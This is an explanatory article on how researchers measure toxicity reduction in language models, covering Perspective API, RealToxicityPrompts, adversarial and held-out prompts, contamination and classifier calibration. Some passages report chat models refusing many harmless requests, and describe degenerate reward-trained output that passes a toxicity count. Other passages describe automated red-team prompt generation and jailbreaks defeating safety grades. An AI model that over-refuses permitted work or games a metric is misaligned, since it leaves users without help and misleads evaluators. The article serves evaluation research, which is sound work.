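# Evaluating Toxicity Reduction in Language Models on Held-Out Adversarial Prompts

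## What toxicity reduction is and how it is tested

Toxicity reduction, or detoxification, is any change to a language model's training data, weights or way of choosing words that is meant to make abusive output rarer. Researchers usually test it by having the model complete the openings of sentences and counting how often a judge, typically an automatic classifier, marks the result as toxic. They compare the counts from before and after the change.

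Most of these tests use the definition of "toxic" from Perspective API, a free service for scoring online comments that belongs to Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable commenting that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition is mostly about manner, so it covers insults but not courteous lies. Hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or race, overlaps with toxicity but is distinct from it, since a writer can express contempt for a group in polite sentences.

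The part about leaving the discussion is open to dispute. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that the same post can drive some readers away and keep others reading. Tests of language models also usually involve no discussion to leave. In practice, the score reflects how closely a text resembles comments that human raters labelled toxic.

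### Why a language model writes toxic text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this twenty times produces a continuation of twenty tokens, about the length of a short sentence. Many studies use nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens. At the standard setting of 0.9, the program keeps only the top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different continuations on different runs, and a model that produces a harmless continuation on one run may produce a toxic one on the next.

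The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and the model learns to predict it too. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored the web pages used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and found 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude some offensive sources. The figure was 2.1% in an open replica of the collection.

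Gehman and colleagues also ran something close to a causal test of whether training text affects toxicity. When they trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, the share of non-toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries rose from 48% to 77%. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it from 48% to 23%. The training text clearly makes a difference, though 23% is still high for a model that had just been trained on about 150,000 cleaner documents.

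Those prompts were the study's main contribution and the origin of the test in its usual form. They are 100,000 half-sentences from web pages, some toxic and most not. Gehman and colleagues gave them to four models, and tested one of these, CTRL, in two settings, one for writing like web pages and one for writing like Wikipedia. Depending on the model and setting, between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Some non-toxic prompts did so for every model, and these tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off inside a stock phrase such as "full of". Presumably an open quotation mark makes it more likely that somebody else's angry words come next. The Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the project's page for general readers, compares the set-up to autocomplete, where software finishes a user's half-written sentence.

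### Detoxification, and training with a reward

A developer can reduce toxicity by filtering the training text, training the finished model further, or leaving the model unchanged and changing how words are sampled from it, for instance by setting the probability of every swearword to zero. Reinforcement learning is a form of further training.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples a continuation of a prompt, a scoring program assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward continuations more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it determines which action (here, the continuation) follows in a given situation (here, the prompt). *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to the negative of a classifier's toxicity score, so the least toxic text earns the highest reward.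 This is an oracle reward because the experiment treats the classifier's score as the true measure of toxicity. The paper's larger question is whether a reward inferred from a model's behaviour can be used in its place.

Reward alone would be a poor guide, since plenty of text is both inoffensive and worthless. A policy that met every prompt with a row of full stops might score very well. Bou and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and charge the policy for drifting away from it. Training maximises

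*average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model*

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling continuations from the trained model, dividing each continuation's probability under the trained model by its probability under the original, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when both models assign the same probability to every continuation, and it grows as the trained model favours text that the original would rarely produce.

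The factor β sets how heavily training penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a polite continuation eight times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so the penalty is 0.21. Roughly speaking, the change is worth making if the continuation scores −0.05 and replaces an insult that would have scored −0.70, because the gain of 0.65 exceeds the penalty. It is not worth making if the replaced continuation already scored −0.07, because the gain is only 0.02.

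The penalty restrains the policy but doesn't guarantee sensible text. When Bou and colleagues trained with a poorly estimated reward, the continuations went off topic, repeated themselves or ended abruptly; one read "Edit.And....". Such text contains nothing rude, so it would pass as a success in a count of toxic outputs.

### The test in five steps

Whatever the method of detoxification, the test follows the same outline. The prompt and the scores below are invented.

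1. The tester chooses prompts. One of them might be "The bus was late again, and when it came the driver". A real test has hundreds or thousands.
2. The model continues each prompt, often several times. Say it runs four times here, and the driver "apologised to everyone", "said the bridge had closed", "called the whole queue a pack of idiots" and "had no change".
3. A judge scores each continuation. The judge can be a classifier, another language model or a person. A classifier of Perspective's kind returns a number between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.02, 0.03, 0.78 and 0.02 for these four.
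4. The tester turns the scores into a rate. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, only the insult counts as toxic, so the toxic rate on this prompt is one in four, or 25%. The toxic rate of the model is the same share taken over all continuations of all prompts.
5. The tester repeats the procedure on the treated model, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. If the driver now at worst "told everyone to hurry up", at 0.21, the rate on this prompt has fallen from 25% to zero.

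Four draws on a single prompt are too few to show a reduction, since the insult might not have come up the second time by chance. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, carried out all five steps on the smallest GPT-2. They took prompts from the 2020 collection, sampled one continuation of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored it with Perspective. From non-toxic prompts, 4.2% of continuations scored 0.5 or higher. Applying DExperts reduced that rate to zero. DExperts changes only the draw. At each token, it raises the probability of words favoured by a helper model trained on non-toxic text and lowers the probability of words favoured by a helper trained on toxic text.

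The 4.2% is consistent with the 48% that Gehman and colleagues reported for the same model in 2020. Surana and colleagues counted single toxic continuations, whereas Gehman and colleagues counted prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Even when each continuation has a small chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 will be toxic is much larger.

Both studies used Perspective to measure toxicity, as much of this research does. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or examine the service and found 61 that evaluate language models with it. The service will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

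### Continuing a fragment and declining a request

The 2020 study tested base models, which have only been pretrained and simply continue text. Most people now use chat models, which have been trained further to answer as an assistant. Because chat models respond to requests, safety testing has shifted towards whether they should comply. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety tests, describes a shift from testing for toxic continuations to testing whether models recognise or reject risky requests. *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring refusal, lists the two as separate things to measure.

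A reply can contain toxic wording without breaking a content policy. For its *GPT-5* tests, OpenAI had language models grade whether each reply broke the company's content policies, rather than whether it was rude. In the GPT-5.5 results, OpenAI traced a low score of 0.868 in the "hate" category to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow even though a faithful translation of an insult contains toxic wording.

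Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the opposite case. The model declined to name a drug dose for injection, then gave specific details of how to inject more safely. Graders flagged replies of this kind as potentially harmful, but such replies need not be disrespectful to anyone, so a toxicity classifier would very likely pass them.

Refusal tests also need to count how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would never produce anything harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used language models to sort the replies of 21 chat models into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. How often a model refused harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts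 and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 29.7% of harmful ones. The figures for unsafe replies are less reliable than those for refusals, because the two judge models agreed well about unnecessary refusals but much less about harm.

Anthropic reports both counts. Its harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of a conversation). On the claude.ai website, which has a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The model refused none of the benign requests without a system prompt and 0.34% on the website. The weights were identical, so the instructions alone cut the failure rate from about 5.3% to under 0.5%. Such a score therefore measures a model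 together with its instructions, whereas a continuation test on a base model normally involves no instructions.

### Why the prompts are unseen and provoking

In either kind of test, a good result on prompts used during detoxification would prove little. If "The bus was late again" had been a training prompt, the model might have learned a polite ending for that sentence and stayed just as toxic elsewhere. Testers therefore use held-out prompts, which they keep out of the training. Gehman and colleagues made sure that the documents they used for further training did not overlap with their prompts.

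Held-out prompts here are those not used during detoxification, though they may have appeared in the model's original training data. The 2020 prompts came from an open replica of GPT-2's training collection. At least 2.3 million documents appear in both the replica and the original, so GPT-2 had probably been trained on some of the prompt sentences with their original endings. Gehman and colleagues suggest that memorised toxicity may be one reason further training failed to remove the problem.

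Held-out prompts can also differ from the training data to different degrees. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) scores models separately on categories of toxicity that the training data covered and on categories it did not, which are a harder test than new examples of familiar insults. Outsiders often cannot know what a chat model was trained on. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to specify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

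The prompts should also be adversarial, meaning that testers select, write or generate them because they tend to draw harmful output. Ordinary prompts produce too few failures to compare models reliably. If two treated models have true toxic rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, a thousand continuations from each would contain about one failure and three, and luck could easily reverse the order. Adversarial prompts produce more failures, which makes such differences easier to detect. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses a "challenging" subset of the 2020 prompts on the ground that it gives a more sensitive test.

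Surana and colleagues saw the effect with DExperts. The treated GPT-2 had produced no toxic continuations from the 2020 prompts, but 1.5% of its continuations were toxic when the prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean minority groups without using slurs. The continuations were also longer, at 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more opportunity to produce toxic text, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

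Rates measured on prompts chosen to provoke a model do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI built its test for GPT-5.6 around cases that its existing models were handling badly, after an older set had become too easy, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For GPT-5.5, it made a separate estimate on conversations sampled to resemble what users send.

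## How the adversarial prompts are chosen and held out

Many detoxification studies use prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of half-sentences, to provoke toxic output. The meaning of a model's toxicity rate on those prompts depends on how the collection's creators chose the sentences.

### How the 2020 collection came about

Gehman and colleagues started with an open replica of GPT-2's training text, made up of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored its sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each of four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or above. A simple random sample would have yielded few toxic sentences, since earlier work had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive or toxic. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt and keeping the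 second as the original continuation. They scored the two halves separately.

Perspective scored about 50,000 of the whole sentences at 0.5 or higher, but only about 22,000 of the prompts. At least 28,000 of the roughly 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts must therefore come from toxic sentences, and they count as non-toxic only because the sentence was cut before the insult. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 48% of non-toxic prompts and 88% of toxic ones. The 48% partly reflects the non-toxic prompts that came from toxic sentences, and half-sentences picked at random from polite text would presumably lead to fewer toxic continuations.

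### The "challenging" subset

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL (in both its settings) to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 in 25 attempts. Of these prompts, 327 had the same result with the detoxified versions of GPT-2 as well. At least a tenth of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from communities that Reddit had banned or restricted. Later papers use a "challenging" subset of 1,199 prompts.

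A prompt can qualify as challenging without producing toxic text most of the time. Suppose each of the five systems had a 10% chance per attempt of producing a continuation that scored 0.9. The chance of at least one such continuation in 25 attempts would be about 93% for each system, and the chance that all five would produce one would be about 69%. Even at 5% per attempt, a prompt would qualify about one time in five.

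The selection used models released between 2018 and 2020, which is more important for anyone testing a model now. Two models could each fail on 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, with no prompt in common. A test set built from the first model's failures would then give the first model a failure rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, although the two are equally toxic overall. The challenging subset has a milder form of this bias. It contains prompts on which the old models failed and omits any on which only a newer model would fail, so comparing GPT-2 with a recent model on this subset is likely to make the recent one look better than it should.

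A tester has to measure whether the prompts are still hard. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* gives results for four base models on the subset and on two other collections. AttaQ has 1,402 adversarial questions, and BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia about professions, religions and other social groups. The figures below are toxicity probabilities, here the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic. The temperature was 0.1, so the models nearly always picked the most likely token.

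| Base model | Challenging subset | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Llama 3.1-8B, a model from 2024, failed on nearly as many of the challenging prompts as GPT-2 Large, and Qwen3-4B failed on fewer than half as many. The same paper also ran the two extremes with 25 attempts at temperature 1.0, where the draws follow the model's own probabilities. GPT-2 Large, a bigger sibling of the GPT-2 that helped to select the prompts, then failed on 99.1% of them. Qwen3-4B failed on 63.7%, which means that more than a third of the "challenging" prompts drew nothing toxic from it in 25 attempts. (Perspective has changed since 2020 as well, so a repeat of the original selection today might not pick the same prompts.)

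AttaQ's figures are low for a different reason, which is that its questions invite answers that are harmful but not necessarily rude. Whether a prompt is adversarial depends on the model and the kind of failure being tested.

Further training can also make models respond toxically again to old prompts. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection to chat models and to versions of them that developers had trained further to reason step by step. Average expected toxicity, a measure based on Perspective scores, was 17.7% for the chat models and 41.9% for the versions trained on written-out reasoning. It was still 40.9% for those versions when the system prompt explicitly forbade toxic content. The further training was not intended to increase toxicity, which is a good reason to keep running an old test even when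 a model family seems to do well on it.

Comparing a model with its own detoxified version avoids most of the unfairness between old and new models, but the way prompts are selected can still exaggerate the improvement. Some prompts are in the subset only because a model that usually handles them well happened to produce a toxic continuation. These prompts would look less toxic on a second attempt even if nobody had changed the model. The "before" figure therefore has to come from fresh continuations, not the ones used for selection.

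### Other ways of finding prompts

Red-teaming is a more direct way to find weaknesses. People or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Human attackers can build on partial successes and try ideas that no web page contains. But they are slow, and they keep only the prompts that worked on the model they attacked, so those prompts have the same bias as the challenging subset.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, automated the writing of adversarial prompts. They sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, the largest GPT-2, without any prompt. They labelled the sentences with an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, then trained a group of new classifiers on the labels. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write prompts, rewarding it when the new classifiers rated GPT-2-xl's continuation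 as toxic and when its prompts differed from one another. Without the reward for variety, the second model wrote prompts consisting almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic continuation.

With that reward in place, the stand-in classifier marked 31% of GPT-2-xl's continuations as toxic, averaged over two generators, compared with under 1% of its unprompted sentences. Neither rate is comparable with others in this field, because Casper and colleagues counted a text as toxic if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.1 or more, whereas the usual cut-off is 0.5. The baseline also used no prompts, so we can't tell how much more toxicity the generated prompts provoke than provoking sentences from the web would. Many of the generated prompts were barely grammatical strings about men, women, gay people and the police, which expose a weakness in the model but which few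 users would type.

For that reason, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue for naturally occurring text in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which extends the 2020 method to 17 languages. For each language, they took 6,250 web documents from each of the four toxicity bands and cut each document in half, which gave 25,000 prompts per language and 425,000 in all. The prompts average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in the older collection, because they were cut from whole documents rather than sentences.

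Toxic documents were hard to find. One of the two main sources Jain and colleagues used already excluded pages containing words from a blocklist, and in nine of the languages fewer than one document in 10,000 was toxic. To fill the gap, they added about 70,000 machine-translated prompts, all in those nine languages. The translations make up 16.8% of the whole collection, but about 31% of the prompts in those languages and presumably more than half of the toxic ones. The toxicity scores of originals and translations correlated at 0.73, so translation kept much of the toxicity but by no means all of it. Results for French or Korean therefore depend much more on translated toxic prompts than results for English do.

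Jain and colleagues compared toxicity across languages for three families of multilingual models. In all of them, it was lowest in Russian and Dutch and high in Hindi and Czech. They conclude that toxicity rises as the amount of available text in a language falls, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score rose slightly, from 0.197 in high-resource languages to 0.207 in medium-resource ones and 0.216 in low-resource ones. BLOOMZ-7B1's averages were 0.182, 0.169 and 0.222. The share of prompts for which at least one of ten GPT-3.5-Turbo continuations was toxic was 26.4%, 28.7% and 27.1%, in the same order. Perspective may also give equally toxic text higher scores in some languages than in others, which would account for part of any difference.

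Across the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the toxicity scores of prompts and their continuations had a correlation of 0.65, so two collections with different shares of toxic prompts will give the same base model different toxicity rates. For models trained on people's preferences between answers, the correlation on highly toxic prompts was only 0.16.

For chat models, the prompts are requests that the model should decline. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, lists several hundred harmful behaviours that testers combine with automated attacks, so the goals stay fixed while the wording varies. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, tests chat systems with AILuminate, which has over 24,000 prompts per language across 12 categories of hazard. People wrote the prompts, and a group of specialised models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. Half of the prompts are for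 practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for official grading.

The choice of prompt collection can change which detoxification method looks best. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on both the challenging subset and the multilingual PolygloToxicityPrompts. These included ProFS, which edits a model's weights, and SafeDecoding, which changes how tokens are drawn. On Qwen3-8B, ProFS had lower average toxicity than SafeDecoding on the challenging subset (0.317 against 0.339), but SafeDecoding was clearly ahead on PolygloToxicityPrompts (0.298 against 0.388).

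### How far the test is from the training

A prompt can be "held out" and still closely resemble the training data. *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case. It used pairs of toxic sentences and neutral rewrites, trained models on 300 of the neutral versions, and built one of its test sets from the toxic originals of those same 300. The models had never seen the toxic wording, but a lower score on this set could mean only that they had learned those particular sentences. The paper also held back 100 toxic sentences for testing, which is a better check, but its table of results by training language uses the toxic originals of the training sentences.

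Some held-out prompts are new to the model but come from the same source as its training data. For example, Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on non-toxic documents from the same web collection as their prompts. The share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 88% to 59%. Such a result shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples, and it lets evaluators estimate results for other prompts picked in the same way. It doesn't support claims about prompts from other sources.

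According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers of AILuminate's prompts wrote more than twice as many as the benchmark needed, and the pool was then split into a practice test and a hidden one. The hidden prompts are unseen, but they come from the same writers as the practice prompts. A developer who trains hard on the practice prompts could therefore do well on the hidden ones and still have a model that is weak against requests the suppliers never thought of.

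**A new topic or kind of toxicity.** Surana and colleagues' test on ToxiGen is an example, because the helper models in DExperts were trained on online comments, not on statements like ToxiGen's. If a treatment lowers toxicity on a kind of abuse absent from its training data, it has probably changed something broader than the model's use of certain words. The ToxiGen result doesn't show this, because Surana and colleagues describe running only the treated model on those prompts. Without a figure for the untreated model, the 1.5% of continuations that were toxic can't be counted as a reduction.

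Evidence conflicts on whether toxicity training in one language carries over to another. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to make the non-toxic one more likely. They then tested the models on toxic prompts in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, with the smallest improvements in Hindi, Korean and Czech. For Llama 3-8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that training in English works across languages because it dampens internal units that respond to toxic prompts in several of them.

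Beniwal and colleagues found poor transfer from English. After English training, the average toxicity of Aya-Expanse-8B across seven test languages rose by about 2 points, from 23 on a 100-point scale. But toxicity also rose by 1.4 points in English, so this result is weak evidence about transfer to other languages. Training on Spanish sentences lowered toxicity in all seven languages. The methods also differ, because Li and colleagues showed the model both what to avoid and what to prefer, while Beniwal and colleagues used only a few hundred neutral sentences.

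Detoxification can carry over to a language left out of training, but confirming that it has requires testing that language. Many of the prompts that Li and colleagues used are professional translations from English, so their test covers foreign wording better than it covers insults specific to another culture. They also note that earlier studies found only limited transfer across languages when the task was to refuse malicious instructions, so the finding does not extend to refusals.

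A model may decline a plain harmful request but comply when it is wrapped in a jailbreak, an input designed to get around the model's safety training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate in standard use, but that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. A good grade on plain requests is therefore no evidence of how a model handles disguised ones. Good results against one list of jailbreaks are evidence about similar jailbreaks, but not necessarily about new kinds of attack.

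Attackers who can adjust their prompts to the finished model generally succeed more often than any fixed list of prompts, so a low toxicity rate on a fixed list does not show that the model can withstand a determined attacker.

### How test prompts leak into training

A held-out evaluation depends on the prompts staying out of training, which is hard to guarantee for a public test set. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts as 99,442 prompts in a single block labelled "train". There is no official test portion, so each research team has to split the data itself, and two papers that report results on held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts may have held out different ones.

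MLCommons (2026) points out that many developers have policies against training on benchmarks, but that even they struggle to keep test data out of ever larger training sets. It cites BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmark quality, which gave 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity, or how long a benchmark stays useful. The difficulty is real, though MLCommons has an interest in this argument because it offers a benchmark with private prompts as the remedy. It also limited access to its practice prompts at the launch of version 1.0, releasing a tenth of them openly and providing the rest on request.

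When the prompts are kept secret, outsiders cannot rerun the official test or check whether the prompts are sensible. The prompts may also become less secret over time, since testing a model that runs on its developer's servers involves sending the prompts there.

The direction of the error depends on what leaked. If harmful requests enter the training data together with model refusals, the model will look safer than it is. With RealToxicityPrompts, a model that had memorised the original endings might look more toxic than it would on fresh sentences, because those endings are on average more toxic than the prompts (0.38 against 0.29). Adding a fixed amount to the measured rate therefore cannot correct for contamination.

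Test prompts can also leak through the researcher's choices, without the model training on them. Developers usually save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep one. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true toxic rate of 5%, and the developer generates one continuation from each checkpoint for each of the same 200 prompts. Each checkpoint would produce ten toxic continuations on average, but the best of the 20 will typically produce about five by luck. If the developer keeps that checkpoint and reports its score, the published rate is about 2.5%, half the true rate.

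Researchers usually choose settings and decide when to stop training using a third group of prompts, the validation set, so that they use the test prompts only once, at the end. Li and colleagues stopped training when the loss on validation data (a measure of prediction error) stopped improving, so the test prompts did not affect that decision. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* separates tuning from testing less strictly. It tried 126 combinations of settings on GPT-2, scoring them on about 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for which the base model's average toxicity exceeded 0.9. Some of these are probably among the 1,199 challenging prompts used for the paper's main results.

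The harm is likely to be small, because the chosen settings also worked on AttaQ and BOLD, which were not used in the search. GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability fell from 7.2% to zero on AttaQ and from 1.4% to zero on BOLD. However, those starting rates were low enough to make both datasets weak tests, and the search may have used the challenging prompts, which are a stronger test.

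## How a classifier decides what counts as toxic

A toxic rate counts the continuations that a judge flagged, whether or not a reader would object to them. In most published tests, the judge is a classifier, a program trained on comments that people have rated. Perspective is the most common one, so its errors, updates and closure affect much of the field's reported results.

### From rated comments to a score

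For *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) studied Perspective's public documentation and interviewed people who had worked on it. They describe how Jigsaw had crowd workers rate comments, including some from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label.

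The workers' instructions were looser than the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while either was enough under the instructions. A rude joke that wouldn't make anyone leave is toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

A neural network then learns to predict the labels from the words. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

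*penalty = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]*

Here y is the label and p is the network's score. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier this way, setting y to the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. If three in ten raters called a comment toxic, the loss is 1.64 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and 0.61 for a score of 0.3, which is the minimum. Over many comments, training pushes the score towards the share of raters who would call similar wording toxic.

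A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to call a text toxic, not how toxic the text is. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. A graphic threat and a common insult could both score 0.95 if nearly everyone would call them toxic. If the average score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the text has not necessarily become half as offensive.

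Perspective also has a length limit that its published documentation doesn't mention. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scores only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for a 20-token continuation, but an insult in the fourth paragraph of a chatbot's reply would not affect the score.

### Whether the score is a probability

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's scores as calibrated because Jigsaw had adjusted them with isotonic regression. This method uses labeled texts to replace each raw score with the share of texts around that score that are toxic, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower adjusted one. Welbl and colleagues also described the scores as calibrated.

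Hartmann and colleagues disagree, citing Jigsaw's release notes from 2017. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a mix that no real body of text resembles. The two accounts are compatible, because an adjustment can be right for a balanced collection and wrong for other text.

The size of the error depends on how rare toxic text is. If only the mix differs from Jigsaw's collection, and the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kinds, then

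*odds that the text is toxic = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)*

where s is the score and π is the true share of toxic text. In a balanced collection the second factor is 1, and a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one, or 80%. Where only 4% of texts are toxic, the same score means odds of about one to six, or 14%, and a text would have to score 0.96 before it was as likely to be toxic as not. Model continuations do differ from online comments in other ways, so these figures show the direction of the error better than its size. Still, they are a good reason not to read the usual cut-off of 0.5 as "more likely toxic than not".

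### How often people agree with Perspective

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores by hand in 2020. Three of them judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83 between their judgements and its scores. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation was 0.65. With so few texts, the eight-point gap could be partly chance, and three researchers who study toxicity are not typical readers. But lower agreement on generated text is unsurprising, because Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote.

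Short continuations are also hard to judge. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often give too little context, and that cutting a text off after a fixed number of tokens can shorten a harmless final word to a rude one. In their human study, they let continuations run to 100 tokens and ended them at a sentence boundary.

That study, done at DeepMind, is much more informative about detoxified models. It used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and several treated versions of it. For some versions, Welbl and colleagues removed training documents that scored above a set limit on Perspective. For others, they sampled up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick an inoffensive one. They also tried PPLM, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxic text during generation, and combinations of these treatments.

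Welbl and colleagues took 300 continuations from each version. At least three raters from a pool of 49 rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". The raters saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added to it. For example, "in nice houses" is harmless alone but toxic after "Poor people don't deserve to live". High-scoring continuations were rare in the treated versions, so the researchers included more of them and weighted the results to correct for this.

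The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the untreated model and 0.48 across all versions. The instructions left several cases open, including sarcasm, neutral reports of crime, quoted abuse and rudeness towards Nazis. Some of the gap between Perspective's scores and the human ratings therefore comes from disagreement among the raters.

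Model versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human toxicity ratings too, so the treatments had reduced toxicity. Perspective's scores for individual texts were less reliable, especially after strong treatment. People rated far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 as toxic than the scores implied, and for the most strongly treated versions, most of those continuations were false positives. The false positives included a description of a pale ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95.

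The table gives the rank correlation between human ratings and the scores from each of two classifiers. Welbl and colleagues trained the BERT classifier on rated comments and also used it to pick continuations.

| Version of the model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Picking among continuations | 0.35 | 0.62 |
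| Strictest filtering and picking | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All three treatments | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The decline is not uniform, since Perspective's correlation with human ratings rose under PPLM. The version with all three treatments also produced only three texts in the highest band, too few to draw conclusions about it. Even so, after the strictest filtering of the training data, Perspective poorly predicted which of the remaining texts people would object to.

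Much of this would happen even if the classifier never changed. Under the formula above, if a treatment cuts the true share of toxic text from 10% to 1%, the probability that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic falls from 31% to 4%, because most of the toxic texts are gone but the harmless ones that score high remain. (Filtering with Perspective also removes the kinds of toxicity that Perspective detects best, a problem discussed later under training against a reward.) A drop in the measured toxic rate from 40% to 10% is therefore probably a real improvement, but a drop from 1% to 0.5% might have more to do with how many harmless texts, such as beer descriptions, score high.

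### What classifiers wrongly flag

Many of the false positives involve the names of social groups. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, 4.1% of the untreated model's continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". After the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% did. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false positives and the rest to be unclear.

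A classifier can give harmless comments high toxicity scores because of the comments it was trained on. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy before release, but users still found harmless comments with high scores. A second audit showed that most training comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic. Even if every label was correct, the network would still learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. In an example from Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a technology conference, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82.

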